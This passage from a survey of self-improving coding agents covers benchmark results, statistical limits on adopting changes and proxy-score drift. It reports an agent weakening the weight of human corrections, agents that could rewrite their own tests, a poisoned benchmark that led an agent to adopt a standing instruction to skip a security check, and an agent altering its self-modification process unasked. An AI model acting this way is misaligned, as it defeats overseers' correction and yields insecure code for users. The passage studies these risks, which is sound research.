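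They do test the estimate against the best score that each agent's descendants later reached. To keep that score out of the estimate, they exclude the agent's own results and the branch containing the best descendant. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.29 for the score that guides the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for the one that guides the Self-Improving Coding Agent. These figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without the weighting, the three correlations are 0.51, 0.41 and 0.44, so the estimate's advantage is much smaller. On Polyglot, the clade estimate was clearly better with or without the weighting.

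### Results of the clade search

Wang and colleagues gave all three systems the same starting agent, the same language models and a budget of 800 tests.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
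| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Self-Improving Coding Agent ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests, when its prompts became too long for the language model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine saves a lot of time, partly because it can run tests and edits in parallel. The SWE-bench scores differ only slightly, at 34 of 60 tasks (56.7%) and 32 of 60 (53.3%).

A longer run used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark, and a budget of 8,000 tests. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini as the language model. The improvement carried over to 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that the resulting agent had not encountered. It solved 83 of them, compared with 72 for its starting agent and 82 for SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, all with the same language model.

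One of the agents had also changed its self-modification process without being asked, adding a loop that made several self-modifications in response to one instruction.

### Letting the improvement procedure change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent gets better at writing changes, but o1 still chooses what to work on, using a fixed prompt. The design also relies on the test tasks requiring the same skills as self-modification. This is reasonable when both are programming, but an agent that got better at writing poems would not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

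*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed prompt. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent receives the locations of the code and earlier results, along with the number of rounds left, and chooses what to change. The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and random choice of parents.

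The new system did about as well as the old one on Polyglot, rising from 14% to 34% on the 50 tasks. Other experiments covered two jobs unlike self-modification. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the final test was how high the robot could raise its body. Each figure is the median of five runs on tasks the agents had not used for improvement.

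| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each job | 59% | 0.348 |

The zeros for paper decisions exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because it answered in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the right one. An existing hand-built reviewer scored 63%. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, so their main benefit was that they didn't need to be adapted by hand.

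The meta agents built themselves tools for managing the search, none of which were in the starting code. One tool recorded the scores of successive versions and calculated whether they were improving. Another kept notes on what had gone wrong. According to these notes, one version predicted 63% of paper decisions correctly but was too harsh, accepting only 25% of papers. A later version predicted only 52% correctly and accepted 94% of papers. The meta agent concluded that it had overcorrected and wrote clearer criteria for rejection.

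Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements in general. They took hyperagents from the first two jobs, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent for grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting agents gave the same grade as human experts 63% of the time. The original meta agent's best attempts had a median score of zero. Transferring only the meta agent gave 62%, and transferring only the task agent gave 10%, so nearly all the benefit came from the improved meta agents.

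This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a system can improve its own search, but the advantage was mostly a head start. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 64% and runs from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. A head start may still help a lot if a program has a deadline.

### What each system can and cannot change

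| System | What the agent can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Success-story algorithm, function experiment | Probabilities of its instructions, including the one for self-modification | The seven instructions, the reward and the undo rule |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | All of its own code | The language model, the tests and the rule of building on the best agent |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools, prompts and way of working | The language models, the tests, the prompt for proposing changes, the archive rules and the choice of parents |
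| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Its own tools, prompts and way of working | The language models, the tests and the rules for choosing what to edit or test |
| Hyperagents, main experiments | Its own code and the procedure for proposing changes | The language model, the tasks, the tests and the choice of parents |

The coding agents write in Python, which can express any computation, so in principle their options include every possible program, although they cannot change the language model's weights or use more computing power than the experiment allows. They consider far fewer changes than that, because the language model has to generate each one. The model learned from human writing and code, so it starts with many concepts that a program editing bytes would lack. Line-by-line editing, repeated attempts and notes on past mistakes were already familiar to people who build agents. The experiments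 show that a system can find and combine such ideas without a list, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find a kind of improvement that its model has no concepts for.

The tests also limit which changes the search builds on. If they only count solved tasks, a change that halves the agent's memory use will not raise its score, so the search is no more likely to build on it. Zhang and colleagues report early experiments in which the agent could also change how the system chose parents, and they suggest letting future agents alter the tasks and the tests. They kept these parts fixed in the main experiments for stability and safety. An agent that could rewrite its own tests could raise its score by making them easier.

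## What repeated testing can guarantee

Self-improving coding agents use test scores to decide which versions to build on. A score reflects luck as well as ability, so an agent that picks the highest-scoring of many versions tends to pick one whose score was inflated by luck.

Suppose an agent produces 100 new versions of itself, all with a true success rate of 50%, and each version takes its own test of 100 tasks. The scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/100}$, or 5 percentage points. The highest of the 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 62.5%, 12.5 points above its true success rate. For $K$ such versions, the expected error is $\kappa_K\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a score and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $\kappa_K$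 is about 1.0 for 4 versions, 1.8 for 16 and 2.5 for 100.

The agent can correct this by testing the winner again on new tasks. Its earlier luck does not carry over, so its expected score is 50%. The new score may still be off by about 5 points in either direction, but it has no upward bias as long as the agent does not use it to choose again. If the agent retested ten versions and picked the one with the highest new score, that score would be about 7.7 points too high.

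Choosing by score still helps if the versions really differ. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real. With independent tests, it is

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true success rates and $e$ is that of the luck. If both are 5 points, the best of 100 versions will lead the average by about 17.7 points, and half of that lead will be real. If $s$ is only 1 point, the winner will lead by about 12.8 points but really be only half a point better.

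### Many decisions on the same tasks

An agent that improves itself makes this kind of choice repeatedly, usually with the same test tasks. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for jobs such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small, reused set of tasks. They measured the real effect on 600 other tasks. After the first successful rewrites, only 4% to 39% of proposals were improvements. By the end of a run, the surviving instruction's score on the reused tasks was 13 to 20 points too high when the system chose with 16 tasks, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

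Testing the first and last instructions on 64 unused tasks removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for adopting a change. The test runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where exactly one of them succeeds. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the new version for each task that counts. The stake grows by half if the new version succeeds and halves if the old one does. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20, as it would after eight straight wins from the start. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

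The 5% applies to each candidate separately, so an agent that tests 100 useless candidates may adopt as many as five on average. Wu and colleagues instead limit the chance of even one such mistake in the whole run by dividing an error budget among the decisions. For example, the first candidate could get 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and so on. Under ZayxShawn's betting rule, the first candidate would then need ten straight wins and the tenth would need 25, so the agent would miss more real improvements as the run went on.

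The evidence on whether stricter rules lead to better agents is mixed. When no large improvement was available, ZayxShawn found that agents that kept every higher-scoring version adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. Between 72% and 100% of these changes brought no measurable benefit, and the weakest agent lost 4.9 points. Hu and Tang did not find this decline in their main study, and over whole runs the stricter rules they tested did no better than keeping the higher-scoring version. One possible reason is that when a version scores high by luck on the reused tasks, later versions have trouble beating it. Hu and Tang also point out that the guarantee for a single candidate no longer holds if the agent first picks the best of several, or reuses the tasks that led to the candidate.

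### Learnability and capacity

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask whether an agent can still learn from limited evidence if it keeps changing what it is able to learn. Under the standard definition they use, a family of predictors is learnable if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, some number of examples is enough for a learner to find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a predictor whose error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the family. The same number has to be enough whatever distribution the examples come from.

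Whether this is possible depends on the family's capacity, which they measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the family can label in every possible way. In one of their examples, an agent sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree $d$ changes sign at most $d$ times, so these polynomials can label $d+1$ numbers in every possible way, but not $d+2$. With degree 99, the agent can fit any labels on 100 examples, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next number correctly.

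Now suppose the agent may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility on the evidence it has. Each step may look like an improvement, but without a limit the capacity can keep growing. The main theorem is that learnability survives if and only if the VC dimension of everything the agent could reach by its own rule for changing itself has a finite limit. If it does, a large enough sample gives accurate scores for all reachable predictors at once, so the agent's path does not matter. If it does not, then for any sample size the agent can reach predictors that fit any labels on a much larger set of inputs, and the examples it has seen may give no information about the remaining inputs' labels.

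The limit has to apply to all the reachable families together. A family with only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move freely between such families can reach every predictor.

An agent that crosses this boundary loses a worst-case guarantee but may still learn well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often succeed where worst-case theory predicts failure, because real data has helpful structure. They worry that an agent cannot rely on that structure indefinitely if it keeps enlarging what it can represent.

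### A validation margin and a capacity cap

They propose two checks for each change. The capacity check requires the new family to lie inside a larger family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most $K(m)$ for $m$ training examples. The validation check requires

$$\widehat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \widehat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

where $\widehat{R}_V$ is the error rate on a separate set of validation examples, $\tau$ is the smallest real improvement the designer wants, and $\varepsilon_V$ is a margin for luck. With high probability, no predictor in the fixed family has a measured error rate more than $\varepsilon_V$ from its true one. The formula counts this margin twice because the old predictor may look worse than it is while the new one looks better.

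If $\varepsilon_V$ is 3 points and $\tau$ is 1 point, a change must cut the measured error rate by at least 7 points to be adopted, and the true rate will then fall by at least 1 point. An agent that starts with an error rate of 40% can therefore adopt at most 30 changes if the best predictor in its family has an error rate of 10%.

The agent can reuse the same validation examples for every decision, because the margin holds for every predictor in the family, including ones the agent has never considered. But it must fix the family, the cap and the thresholds before it sees those examples. The examples must also be independent draws from the same unchanging source as its future work.

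The agent must not be able to weaken the checks. Wang and colleagues suggest making them unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or applying a further check to any change to them. The further check would also need protection, and they do not claim to have solved that problem.

Good results today may also be weak evidence of how the agent will respond to correction later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, describe an agent that learns from task rewards and human corrections but gradually edits its learning rule to give the corrections less weight. Its task performance can keep rising while each correction has less effect.

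### Changes as random draws

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study agents that keep their language model fixed and change the instructions, code and tools around it. They separate a candidate's effect on tasks that the agent now fails from its effect on tasks where it now succeeds. Let $Z$ be the agent's failure rate. Suppose the candidate adds at least $\lambda$ to the overall success rate through tasks the agent now fails, and that its success rate on the other tasks changes by at most $\delta$ on average, counting rises and falls alike. Then

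$$\text{overall gain} \ge \lambda - (1-Z)\,\delta$$

since in the worst case all the changes on the other tasks are losses. For an agent that fails 40% of its tasks, a candidate with $\lambda = 0.10$ and $\delta = 0.10$ gains at least 4 points. If $\delta$ were 0.20, the formula would guarantee no gain.

The agent has to estimate these quantities from tests, which weakens the guarantee. If each estimate may be off by 2 points, the guaranteed gain falls from 4 points to about 0.6. The guaranteed gains add up over a run, even when later changes depend on earlier ones. If the error probabilities of all the steps sum to at most 5%, the guarantee on the total gain holds with probability at least 95%.

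Cai and colleagues treat each attempt to generate a change as a random draw, which may return nothing usable. Let $P$ be the probability that one attempt meets the target, and $P^+$ the probability that it does so with enough room for measurement error. For $N$ independent attempts, the probability of adopting a change that meets the target lies between

$$(1-\beta)\left[1-(1-P^+)^N\right] \quad\text{and}\quad 1-(1-P)^N$$

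where $\beta$ is the probability that some measurement is misleading. With $P = 0.05$, $P^+ = 0.02$, $\beta = 0.05$ and 50 attempts, it lies between 60% and 92%. If $P$ is zero, better testing cannot help. $P$ may also change after each adoption, and Cai and colleagues construct a case in which one successful update leaves no chance of another.

The first testing rule cannot approve changes once an agent's success rate is above a certain ceiling, because it counts the full allowance $\delta$ as a possible loss. With $\delta = 0.10$ and a combined measurement error of 2 points, the ceiling is 89%, so the rule cannot approve any further change to an agent that already succeeds on 90% of its tasks. A second rule deducts only the losses it measures for the particular candidate, plus a margin for error, so it can approve changes above that ceiling. But as an agent approaches perfection, the remaining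 gains shrink, and in the worst case the number of test runs needed to confirm a gain grows at least in inverse proportion to the agent's remaining distance from perfection.

An experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks, compared three ways of generating changes. A change met the target if failed tasks contributed at least 5 points and the average change on the other tasks was at most 50 points. The system based its decisions on 48 tasks. Cai and colleagues then checked every candidate on 56 other tasks, running each task three times.

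| How the system generated changes | Met the target in the later check | Passed the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 37 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| By revising them without knowing which answers were right | 25 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| By revising them with pass or fail results | 33 of 96 | 0 of 96 |

The agent rejected one good candidate for lack of evidence. In the original test, the candidate gained an estimated 14.6 points on failed tasks, but the lower end of the confidence interval was 3.8 points, just below the target. In the later check, it raised the number of successful runs from 56 to 89 out of 168.

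The other figures are less certain. For independent generation, the interval around 37 out of 96 extends from 13.5% to 64.6%. The target was also too loose to guarantee an overall gain. In the group of tasks with the rejected candidate, the agent had originally failed 39 of 56, so a 50-point drop on the other 17 could lower the overall score by about 15 points, three times the contribution required from failed tasks.

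### A check that is always right

The statistical guarantees all allow some errors. Moser and colleagues ask whether an automatic verifier could avoid them altogether. In their simplest model, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The verifier receives the current program, $p$, and a candidate, $q$. It must always reach a decision, and must accept $q$ if and only if $q$ improves on $p$.

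No such verifier exists, because the candidate mentioned earlier does badly if accepted and well if rejected. To build this candidate, Moser and colleagues start with a program $p$ that scores 0. For any program text $e$, one can write a second program that runs the verifier on $e$, then outputs 0 if the verifier accepts and 1 if it rejects. By Kleene's recursion theorem, some candidate $q$ behaves exactly like the second program built from $q$'s own text, so the verifier is wrong about $q$ whether it accepts or rejects.

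An agent might need only one good candidate, so Moser and colleagues also consider a searcher that must return an improvement from a list of proposals if there is one. A similar construction defeats it. The first proposal outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, and all the others are copies of $p$. Adding randomness does not help either. If a verifier flips coins and errs at most a third of the time, a slower program could try every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer, which would make it an error-free verifier. The bad candidate exists even if the verifier is kept secret, though secrecy may stop an opponent from writing it.

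The difficulty disappears if the designer limits how many proposals the searcher considers, how long each may take to generate, and how long each may run. The searcher can then simulate them all. A candidate that tried to run the whole search inside itself would exceed its time limit and score 0. The searcher's results are always correct, but they cover only what programs do within the time limit.

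### A rising score and a falling result

Moser and colleagues show how an agent can go wrong even with such an error-free searcher. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the test counts only right answers that arrive within a time limit, while the true score counts every right answer, however late. The original program gets all ten right, but just too late for the test. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but makes it give up on another.

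| Updates | Right and in time | Right but late | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The searcher accepts every update because each one raises the test score. If there are $2k$ tasks instead of ten, $k$ such updates bring the test score up to $k$ and halve the true score. This is not due to chance, so testing on new tasks with the same time limit would not reveal the problem. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit. If late answers were worthless, these updates would be real improvements, so the designer has to know whether late answers have value.

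Cai and colleagues prove that if the proxy score never differs from the true score by more than $\epsilon$ for any output, a gain of $\gamma$ in the expected proxy score means a gain of at least $\gamma - 2\epsilon$ in the expected true score. The $2\epsilon$ is subtracted only once for a whole run, because the bound depends only on the first and last versions. But the original program in the table has the lowest possible proxy score and the highest possible true score, so in that example $\epsilon$ is as large as it can be and the bound guarantees nothing.

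This kind of drift also occurs in real systems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model's reviews of code became more favourable while the code got worse. In another case it describes, Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in a benchmark that rewarded an agent for skipping a security check on websites. The part of the agent that edits its code then added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark.

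### Which assumptions real systems meet

The self-improving coding agents meet some of these assumptions. They run for a limited time, produce a limited number of candidates, and in the main experiments cannot edit their tests. The largest gains are also too big to be luck. If all 80 new agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run had been no better than the first, which scored 20%, and each had taken the full 200 tasks, the best would have scored about 27%. The actual best score was 50%.

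The systems rarely meet the assumptions about data. They test successive versions on the same benchmark, and its tasks are not a random sample of what users will later ask for. A cap on capacity is also hard to apply. Wang and colleagues need an upper bound on capacity that holds even when an agent changes several parts of itself at once, and they call finding one an open problem. For a program that calls a large language model, such a bound may be too loose to be useful.

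### Candidates nobody has listed

A test can cover a candidate that nobody has thought of yet in two ways. The agent can draw new tasks after it has fixed the candidate, and then it does not matter where the candidate came from or what ideas it uses. Or the agent can use a set of tasks large enough to accurately score every candidate in a family that the designer described in advance.

The costs are very different. Suppose the agent wants its measured success rates to be within 5 points of the true ones, all at once, with 95% probability. A standard bound for $N$ candidates requires

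$$n = \frac{\ln(2N/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2}$$

tasks.

| Candidates covered | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| One, fixed before the test | 738 |
| 100, all listed before the test | 1,659, shared by all |
| 100, found one after another | 1,659 new ones for each, or 165,900 |
| Every program of 1,000 bytes | About 1.1 million, shared by all |

Without a list, the agent needs 100 times as many tasks to test 100 candidates in this way. Statistical methods for reusing a test set more safely can reduce that number. But the program with 1,000 hours left earns its 10 points an hour by finishing ten tasks, so it can complete only about 10,000 at its present speed. It could test only a handful of candidates this thoroughly, and would then have little time left to benefit from them. It needs fewer tasks if it looks only for large improvements.

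These figures assume that the test measures everything that matters. This is hardest to ensure for unfamiliar kinds of candidate, because the designers chose the test before they knew what the candidate might do. For example, if the program found a way to rent a second computer, the change could pass every test of points per hour, and repeating the test would not reveal the rental cost because the test doesn't measure it.
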